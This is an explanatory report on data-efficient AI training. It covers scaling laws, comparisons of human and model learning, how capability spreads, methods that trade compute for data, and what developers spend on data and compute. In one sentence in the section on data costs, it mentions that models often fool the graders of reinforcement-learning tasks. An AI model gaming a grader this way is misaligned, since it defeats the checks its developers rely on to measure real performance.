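# Data-efficient AI: who can build frontier models, open-weight release and control of the spread of capability

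## Training data, computing power and the ways capability spreads

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little training data an AI model needs to reach a given level of performance. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents have very little of it. Developers train them on more text than a hundred thousand children take in while growing up. If models needed less data, smaller companies and poorer countries might be able to build models that only a handful of firms can build now, and restricting chips might become a less effective way for governments to restrict AI. But greater data efficiency could also have the opposite effect, because some known ways of saving data use extra computing power, which favours whoever already owns the most chips.

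### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from the tokens so far. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct next tokens slightly more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

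Post-training comes next and turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and finishes tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a fairly full account of both stages in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). It reports pretraining its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. The company then trained separate specialist versions for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned first from high-quality worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs.

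Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much as predicting. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For V4-Pro that part is 49 billion parameters, and only those count:

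6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the pretraining compute more than thirtyfold. The figure excludes post-training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a strong Chinese model from 2026 took less than half the pretraining compute of the American flagship from three years earlier.

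### The scaling law

How good a model does a developer get for a given number of parameters and tokens? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can eliminate, because the next word in natural text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. Fitting the formula gives the constants A, B, α and β.

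Training is so expensive because the exponents are small. With β at 0.35, doubling the data reduces the data penalty by only about a fifth.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to split it between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that each doubling of model size should come with a doubling of training tokens. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this rule minimises loss for a given *training* budget and does not account for the cost of running the model. A developer who expects millions of users has good reason to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model costs less to run.

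### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how little compute, or money spent on compute, a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It is easy to confuse with data efficiency, but one can improve while the other gets worse.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, that used compute more efficiently than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but used data less efficiently. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute but had only 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

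The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much extra data can reduce the compute needed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that if both exponents are about 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to give the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With those values, a model of about 45 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens would match Gopher's loss with about half the compute and three times the data.

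By the same calculation, a developer can make up for having less data by using more compute, but the compute required rises steeply as the data shrinks. Suppose a developer starts from the best split between model size and data, then loses half the data. To keep the same loss, the model has to be about 2.5 times as large, and total compute rises by a quarter. With only a quarter of the data, the model has to be 16 times as large, and total compute quadruples.

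Suppose instead that somebody finds a method that lets a model learn as much from one token as it previously did from two. The same model then reaches the same loss with half the tokens and, because compute is proportional to tokens, half the compute. A company with few chips gains nothing from the first option, which it doesn't have enough compute for, but gains a great deal from the second. It's rarely clear from headlines about "learning from less data" which of the two has happened.

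### The comparison with people

People learn from far less data than frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, but that applies only at the top of the range for models. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 165,000 times the person's total.

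The estimate for humans is fairly reliable. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a person hears about 200 million words by the age of 20, and that someone who also reads a lot takes in perhaps 400 million. A child who hears little speech may reach only 30 million, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Many people think the comparison is unfair, most often because they see hundreds of millions of years of natural selection as a newborn's real pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It holds about 3 gigabytes at most, of which one or two percent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes. Patel thinks evolution probably passed on a good learning rule, or good built-in goals for learning. Frank allows for a bit more,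 such as innate "core knowledge" of objects and other agents, or brain wiring that steers a child quickly towards the right concepts.

The storage argument answers only one version of the objection. The remaining version is the interesting one for AI developers, because a researcher might rediscover a compact learning rule and describe it in a paper.

Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. An educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but developers pay hundreds of human experts to produce examples for each new skill they want a model to have. This is true of skills that developers train into the weights, but less true of what a model can do with an example in its prompt, where, as Frank notes, large models adapt to new tasks quite flexibly.

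The other common objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting all of this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still hundreds or thousands of times less than V4-Pro's corpus. But the comparison depends heavily on the unit. A common estimate for the output of one human retina is ten million bits a second. Over the waking hours of a twelve-year-old's life, that comes to around four times as many bits as it takes to store V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens.

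Patel's better argument is that people born blind or deaf miss a vast share of this sensory stream, yet are as intelligent as anybody else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably also take in fewer than 200 million language tokens. It is hard to see how the volume of sensation could explain children's advantage over models. The quality of a child's input may matter more than the amount. Frank points out that adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what the child says, whereas a model in pretraining gets text that wasn't written for it and cannot ask questions. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, likewise attributes the child's advantage to how children learn from information rather than how much of it they get.

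Another objection is that models could close the gap just by growing, since larger models need less data and the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. The scaling law limits how much growth can help. At the best split of compute, with equal exponents, the size penalty and the data penalty are equal. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could double without raising the total loss. That happens when the data falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. Patel, using the constants from the Chinchilla paper, gets about 10. Both figures are far below the thousands needed to close the gap. Extrapolating a formula from 16-billion-parameter models to infinite size is uncertain, and the formula only describes the standard way of training. Still, the shortfall is so large that people must be learning in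 some different way.

The size of the gap is still uncertain. Frank warns that researchers test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. Models also know far more facts than any person, and some of those trillions of tokens must go toward that breadth. The human example doesn't show how much compute a learner like that would need on chips, which determines who could afford to build one.

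### How capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to many others. It can happen in several ways, which differ mostly in how much work the recipient still has to do.

- **Independent training.** A second developer collects its own data, buys or rents its own chips and trains its own model. The whole bill from the sums above falls due.
- **Learned methods.** Developers pick up one another's techniques from papers, published code and new employees. They still have to train a model, but they can do it better or more cheaply.
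- **Copied outputs.** A developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers, which is called distillation.
- **Released weights.** The first developer publishes the parameters themselves. Anyone can then download, run and modify this "open-weight" model without paying for pretraining.
- **Stolen weights.** An intruder or an insider copies the same files without permission. The thief gets what a download would have provided, and the developer may not know that it has happened.

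One model can involve several of these. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro itself. Its optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) was Muon, which other researchers had already described, and it used a technique for keeping training stable that it credits to OpenAI. DeepSeek then published its own methods and the model's weights.

Patel thinks that copied outputs explain most of how followers keep up. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four months in 2026, by Epoch AI's index, which Patel explains by saying that progress comes mainly from data. Anyone with access to a public model can collect its answers, but nobody can work out its training tricks from them. That seems right about the answers, though DeepSeek's own borrowing shows that followers can also adopt tricks once somebody writes them up. If Patel is right, data efficiency may not level the field,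 because followers would lose their best way of keeping up if the next large gain came from a learning method that its inventor kept secret.

In early December 2026, the leading public models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and about three months behind.

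## How models learn from less data, and what that costs in compute

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows about 3 percent, according to estimates cited by Kim, Kotha and colleagues in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). So researchers have begun to ask what a developer with plenty of chips but too little text should do. It could build a larger model, train on the same text many times, train several models and combine them, or have another model rewrite the text. These methods all work up to a point, mostly by using more compute. A better learning algorithm could save both data and compute, but improvements so far are modest.

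### Larger models

The scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, limits what size alone can do. Suppose a developer raises the number of parameters N by 1 percent and cuts the number of tokens D by 1 percent. Compute stays the same. The size penalty A/N^α falls by about α percent, and the data penalty B/D^β rises by about β percent. At the best split of compute these two changes cancel out, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

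The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. For an infinitely large model to reach the same loss with a smaller dataset D′, its data penalty has to equal that total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are about α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a limit of about 8.5. (The earlier figure of 7 came from setting both exponents to 0.35.)

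The compute needed rises steeply well before the limit. By the same formula, cutting the data sixfold takes a model about 100 times as large and 17 times the compute. Cutting it eightfold takes a model about 12,000 times as large and 1,500 times the compute. But the formula describes ordinary training with a single pass over the text, so a developer can get past the limit by training differently.

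### Repeating the text

The simplest change is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four epochs, or full passes over the text, are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, as Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues note in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). Four passes over 100 billion tokens take the same compute as one pass over 400 billion, so the developer needs a quarter of the text and pays roughly the same bill.

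With more passes, the model starts to memorise the training text. Its predictions of that text keep improving while its predictions of unseen text stall and then get worse, which researchers call overfitting. Kim and colleagues studied how to delay this, using only 200 million tokens of web text but setting no limit on compute. They first tuned the usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model. Their best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

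The remedy was an old one, weight decay. At every step of training, weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to hold on to accidental details of the text. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For their larger models, Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was about 30 times higher. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, along the curve

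L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, and the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match that. The 1.4-billion-parameter model that they actually trained already saved a factor of 2.09, so this result doesn't depend much on the extrapolation.

### Combining several models

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions the developer averages. Kim and colleagues trained each member on the same 200 million tokens, but with a different random starting point and data order. As they added more 300-million-parameter members, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, which is lower than the loss of a single infinitely large model. Training each member for longer and with less weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27.

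Those settings would make a single model overfit, but Kim and colleagues think they help an ensemble because each member picks up different useful patterns in the text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for a simplified kind of network. Late in training, test error grows because the predictions depend more and more on random differences between runs, and averaging the members' predictions removes much of that variation. Under this theory, as compute grows, the number of members should grow at least as fast as the training time of each.

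Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble would reach a loss of 3.17 if both the number and the size of its members went to infinity. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The best ensemble they actually trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. By their rule of thumb, each member makes 16 passes over the text, so training all five takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 80 times the compute of training one such model for a single pass. Their fits on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the reduction factor stays about the same as the dataset grows.

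An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but distillation removes most of the extra. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain. Distillation increases the compute used in training, because the developer has to train the ensemble, generate the text and then train the final model.

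Kim and colleagues saved the most data when they further trained an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They estimated that the ensemble used data 17.5 times as efficiently.

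That number probably overstates the saving. The 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier paper, and changing the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. A better-tuned run on the full dataset would presumably have scored higher too. The saving may not have required much compute, though. An ensemble of only four models scored 40.4 percent, and it would use more training compute than the 73-billion-token run only if each model made more than about four and a half passes over the data.

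### The Slowrun competition

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), from the research company Q Labs, is a public competition to reach the lowest loss on unseen text after training on only 100 million tokens of web text. In the unlimited track, contestants may use up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched a standard baseline trained on 1 billion tokens.

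The tenfold saving in data took something like 170 times the baseline's compute. The ensemble that set the record that day took about 44 hours on 16 chips, or roughly 700 chip-hours. The baseline is the best of three model sizes trained with Nanochat, a small open-source training program. The largest size has around a billion parameters, so one pass over a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or some four hours on one H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed. The ratio would be higher if one of the smaller baseline models did best.

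At the rate Q Labs gives for its first baseline, the whole run cost only about $1,350. But applying the same multiple to the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would give about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 80 times the training compute of GPT-4.

Q Labs has since reduced the compute the method needs. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble of separately trained models with a few long training runs that each yield many models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls over two epochs until the model settles, and the program saves a copy. Then the rate jumps back up, and the model moves towards a different solution.

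Each new copy also trains to match the predictions of the copy before it. Those predictions carry more information than the text alone because they include a probability for every possible next token, not just the one that came next. At the end, a small sample of text not used in training determines how much each copy counts in the average. Copies that are mediocre on their own often get a large weight because they are right in places where the others are wrong.

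The table below shows how quickly the returns from more passes over the data fall. The first two rows come from applying Mandal and colleagues' reference curve to the losses they list for ordinary training.

| Total passes over 100 million tokens | Method | Loss | Fresh tokens the baseline needs | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | 3.802 | 230 million | 2.3× |
| 4 | One model | 3.365 | 400 million | 4.0× |
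| About 56 | q0 | 3.048 | 1 billion | 10× |
| 256 | q0 | 3.003 | 1.2 billion | 12× |
| 960 | q0 | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 12.9× |

Compute rises roughly in line with the number of passes. Going from 4 to 56 passes multiplies the compute by 14 and cuts the data needed by a further factor of 2.5. Going from 56 to 960 multiplies the compute by another 17 and cuts the data by another factor of 1.3. The largest run used around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, counting all five times the model runs its middle layers for each token. That is about 270 times what a billion-parameter model would need for one pass over 1.29 billion tokens.

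The saving in the first row comes from Q Labs' model being larger and better tuned than the Nanochat baseline, not from repetition. These differences also explain part of the later savings. Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that already repeats its data, so their 5.17 and Q Labs' 12.9 aren't comparable.

The gains carry over to tests of knowledge and common sense. Mandal and colleagues found a 16-fold data saving on the average score of three such tests. The compute needed to run the model is a bigger worry. The best 256-pass version averages the outputs of 128 copies, all of which must run for each token. The team suggests distilling them into a single model but hasn't tried it.

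### Time as well as chips

Heavy repetition takes a lot of time as well as computing power, and a developer with enough money can buy more chips more easily than it can shorten training. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, using different batch sizes. Large batches let thousands of chips work on one batch at once, but small batches gave better models when data was repeated. For the largest model, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977, probably because small batches make the model's adjustments noisier, which makes memorisation harder.

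Small batches mean many more steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Extrapolating from 1.5 billion parameters, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. That is a long extrapolation, but a company still can't count on finishing the hundredfold repetition on schedule by using a hundred times as many chips, because extra chips speed up each step only up to a point. Min found that under a fixed deadline, a smaller batch on fewer chips could beat a larger batch on more.

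Some of Min's other improvements add almost no compute. One cuts the documents into new training sequences on every pass, so the model never trains on quite the same sequence twice. Together with two changes to how the model represents tokens, this raised the number of useful passes from 20 to 32 for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for the smallest.

### Synthetic text

Another way to get more out of a small dataset is to have a language model rewrite it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) again used 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote each document 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. Training on the originals and the rewrites together improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48.

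Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original last, raised the saving to a factor of 1.64. The best method reached 1.80. It split each original into pieces and had Llama write a passage before each new piece, explaining how that piece follows from the text before it.

Generating the rewrites took around ten times the compute that a 300-million-parameter model needs for 16 passes over the original text. Llama produced about 3.7 billion tokens from 164,000 documents, with an average of 708 tokens per rewrite. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

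The rewrites probably also contain some of what Llama learned from the trillions of tokens Meta trained it on. The team gives reasons to think that this isn't the whole explanation, such as earlier work in which models improved by rewriting their own training data. But they didn't train a rewriting model from scratch on the scarce text, because a good enough one would have cost too much. A developer that uses another developer's model in this way needs less data of its own partly because it benefits from the data used to train that model.

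Some people credit children's fast learning to an innate head start, and synthetic text might give models a substitute for it. Several groups have tried training models on artificial patterns before any natural language, such as long strings of correctly nested brackets or a grid of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. They hope the model picks up general habits, such as keeping track of what is still open, and then needs less text to learn a language. Earlier papers reported up to 8.6 percent lower perplexity.

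Stern and colleagues found no such benefit when both methods got the same total compute. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating the text worked better than using compute to train on brackets or grids. They reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4 percent, but it vanished when they changed the model's random starting values, because the change improved the ordinary model more. The models also forgot the artificial patterns during later training on text.

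When Stern and colleagues gave the artificial stage compute on top of the normal budget, it did help at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

### Different ways of learning

A typical diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, instead of always predicting the next token as an autoregressive model does. Every pass over a text is therefore a different exercise, and repetition stays useful for longer. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models do better when training data is limited. But the advantage appears only after many passes, so the developer again needs more compute. Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that none of the recent work on data-efficient pretraining,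 including the work on diffusion, had tuned weight decay and similar settings. Diffusion's lead might be smaller against an autoregressive model trained with strong weight decay.

The Slowrun provides better evidence of data savings that don't need extra compute. One track limits each run to an hour on eight chips. Between late February and late April 2026, contestants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, while run time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. Measured against the Nanochat reference curve, the data saving rose from about 3.9 to 6.1 times. The improvements came from many small changes to the network, the optimizer and the training schedule.

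A second track allows only 15 minutes. By April its record was 3.332, better than February's 47-minute result on the same text, with less than a third of the compute. The models are tiny, and contestants keep whichever changes happen to work on this benchmark, so some of the progress may not transfer.

Flapping Airplanes, a company in San Francisco, is seeking a much bigger advance in training AI with less data and less compute. It started in late 2025 and raised $180 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, as Stanciuc reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). In TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, the three founders say they take inspiration from the brain but don't feel bound to copy it.

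One of the company's founders, Smith, argued that a millionfold improvement in data efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular industry, according to TBPN Digest (2026). That would be true only if data were the sole obstacle. A millionfold improvement on V4-Pro would mean learning from 33 million tokens, several times fewer than a person takes in by adulthood. The company doesn't seem to have published any results, so its valuation mainly reflects what investors hope for.

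A new learning method could also need very little text but a lot of compute per word. Kim and colleagues got their best results from models with up to 140 times as many parameters per token as the usual rule recommends.

### Sorting the methods

Some of these methods save data by using more compute, some save both data and compute, and some save data by using better text. Repeating text up to about four times is a borderline case because it hardly changes the compute needed.

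| Kind of saving | Method | Data saving | Price in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought with compute | Larger model, single pass | Up to 8.5× in theory | 17× for a sixfold saving |
| Bought with compute | Strong weight decay and repetition | 2.1× | About 8 passes with a very large model |
| Bought with compute | Ensembles and hundreds of passes | 3.75× to 12.9× | Up to several hundred times |
| Bought with compute | Diffusion language models | Depends on the number of passes | Many passes |
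| Also cuts compute | Better networks, optimizers and schedules | About 1.6× in two months of the Slowrun | Slightly longer runs, or shorter ones for the same loss |
| Also cuts compute | New learning rules modelled on the brain | None published | Unknown |
| Better data | Rewritten text | 1.5× to 1.8× | About ten times the small model's training, for the rewriting |
| Better data | Filtered text | Up to 10× in one comparison | None in training |

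Rewritten text could go in either of two groups, because improving the data this way takes compute. Min reports that Fang and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated training on a filtered dataset can beat using the same compute to train on a dataset ten times as large.

Only some of these methods have been used beyond small experiments. Kim and colleagues note that developers of the strongest open models already train on rewritten text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens using Muon, the optimizer that beat the others in Q Labs' tests on 100 million tokens. The methods with the largest savings, ensembles and hundreds of passes over the same data, have the weakest evidence at scale. That evidence comes from experiments on at most a few billion tokens, thousands of times less text than a frontier model trains on.

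## What data costs a developer, and whom it keeps out

Kim and colleagues and Q Labs both ran their experiments on web text that anyone can download for free. A developer that needed only a tenth as much of this text would save almost nothing on data. Developers mostly pay instead for answers that lawyers and doctors write, simulated offices where a model practises tasks, and the rights to some books and news. The largest developers spend a lot on these, but several times more on compute.

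### Where the money goes

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the company's R&D compute cost about $5 billion that year. If the two figures cover the same activities, about $2.8 billion went to staff, data and everything else.

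Final training runs for the models OpenAI released took only 9.6 percent of its R&D compute spending, or about $500 million. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs for a year's worth of models took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax (roughly $32 million) and 12.3 percent at Z.ai (roughly $27 million). These estimates rest on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were, and could be off by a factor of two.

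Neither Chinese company reports a separate figure for data, but Epoch AI's breakdown of their 2025 accounts gives a rough upper limit. Excluding the cost of running models for customers, 51 percent of MiniMax's spending went to R&D compute, 17 percent to staff and 31 percent to everything else. Z.ai's shares were 60, 24 and 16 percent. Data from outside suppliers presumably falls under "everything else", along with marketing, offices and legal fees.

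Compute spending at the leading American developers has grown sharply. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, 2026). It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as developing them.

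### What developers pay for data

Much of the newer spending goes on environments and tasks for reinforcement learning. An environment is software for the model to act in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction plus a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain asked 18 people in the industry about prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a rare complicated one costs $20,000. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

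Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on training compute for each task, so even here compute usually costs more than the data, and a badly made task wastes that compute. Models often find ways to fool a grader, so builders have to test and revise their tasks many times. The founder of one environment company said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

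The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That sum is about a twentieth of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

Suppliers of expert-written data have grown quickly too. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training examples, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its competitor Handshake's revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million, according to *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information).

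*Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, reports rough estimates that the whole industry spends over $10 billion a year on data, with nearly all of it coming from about five companies. That seems high. Mercor's revenue for all of 2025 was below $614 million, and two of the other big suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, took in about $1 billion each, so in-house work and licences would have to account for much of the rest. Even $10 billion is well under half of the roughly $24 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent on compute in 2025.

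The only figure from a developer is lower still. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on a year's training data and expected that amount to fall. The $500 million would have been less than 3 percent of OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending, which TechSpot put at $19.18 billion.

Copyright can cost more, but less predictably. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The settlement covered copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use, and a developer that buys and scans used books pays far less per title. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to license its news. A company the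 size of Anthropic can absorb costs like these, but a $1.5 billion settlement would bankrupt most start-ups.

Developers would spend far more on data if they had to pay everyone whose writing they use. Kandpal and Raffel argued in 2025 that training data should be the most expensive part of a language model. They estimated that paying people to write the training text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Developers avoid nearly all of this cost because the text already exists and they mostly take it without paying.

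### How much progress has come from data

Data may matter more to progress than its share of spending suggests. In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that separated the effects of better pretraining data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered web crawl). The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

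At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. The gains hardly depended on each other. Adding one effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations.

The largest of these runs used about a millionth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, and the researchers suspect that data quality matters less for big models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less room for good text. A large model has room for both, and strict filtering might leave so little text that training would have to repeat it dozens of times.

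The experiment also understates the value of research on models. Much of that research went into keeping huge training runs stable and fast, which hardly matters in a small run. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which the researchers think accounts for many of the gains of the last two years.

A researcher had argued for the same view in August 2025, mostly from experience of training models. One example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The researcher attributed this to Alibaba's data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in benchmarks. But Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so at the same model size Qwen3 also used about 18 times as much compute. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better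 data rather than more training.

The experiment also has a problem, because text that resembles an exam will raise exam scores whether or not it improves other abilities. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, probably because such material was of little help on the tests.

Even if data drove most of the progress, it didn't necessarily keep anyone out. Every collection in the experiment is public, so a newcomer gets the twelvefold gain for free. Making such a collection is also fairly cheap. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) puts the whole FineWeb-Edu project, which filtered 15 trillion tokens for educational value, at about 80,000 chip-hours. That would cost $120,000 to $240,000 at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. In one comparison, a model trained on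 38 billion of the filtered tokens did as well as one trained on 300 billion unfiltered tokens.

Synthetic text costs more. The same article reports that the American company Arcee used over a million chip-hours to produce about 8 trillion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million at the same prices. Developers would normally record this as compute, so part of their compute spending is spending on data. The article suggests that if better data reduces the training compute needed by a factor of m, a developer can spend up to 1 − 1/m of its original compute budget on the data and still break even, which is 83 percent for a sixfold reduction.

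### A worked budget

Suppose a developer spends 70 percent of its budget on compute, 10 percent on data and 20 percent on staff. These shares are illustrative, though the ratio of compute to staff is close to that at MiniMax and Z.ai. A new method then lets the developer buy a tenth as much data. How much it saves overall depends on how its compute spending changes.

| After a tenfold cut in data needs | Compute | Data | Staff | Total |
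|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget, for comparison | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Compute stays the same | 70 | 1 | 20 | 91 |
| All compute triples | 210 | 1 | 20 | 231 |
| Only the final run triples | 84 | 1 | 20 | 105 |
| Only the final run needs a tenth of the compute | 63.7 | 1 | 20 | 84.7 |
| All compute falls to a tenth | 7 | 1 | 20 | 28 |

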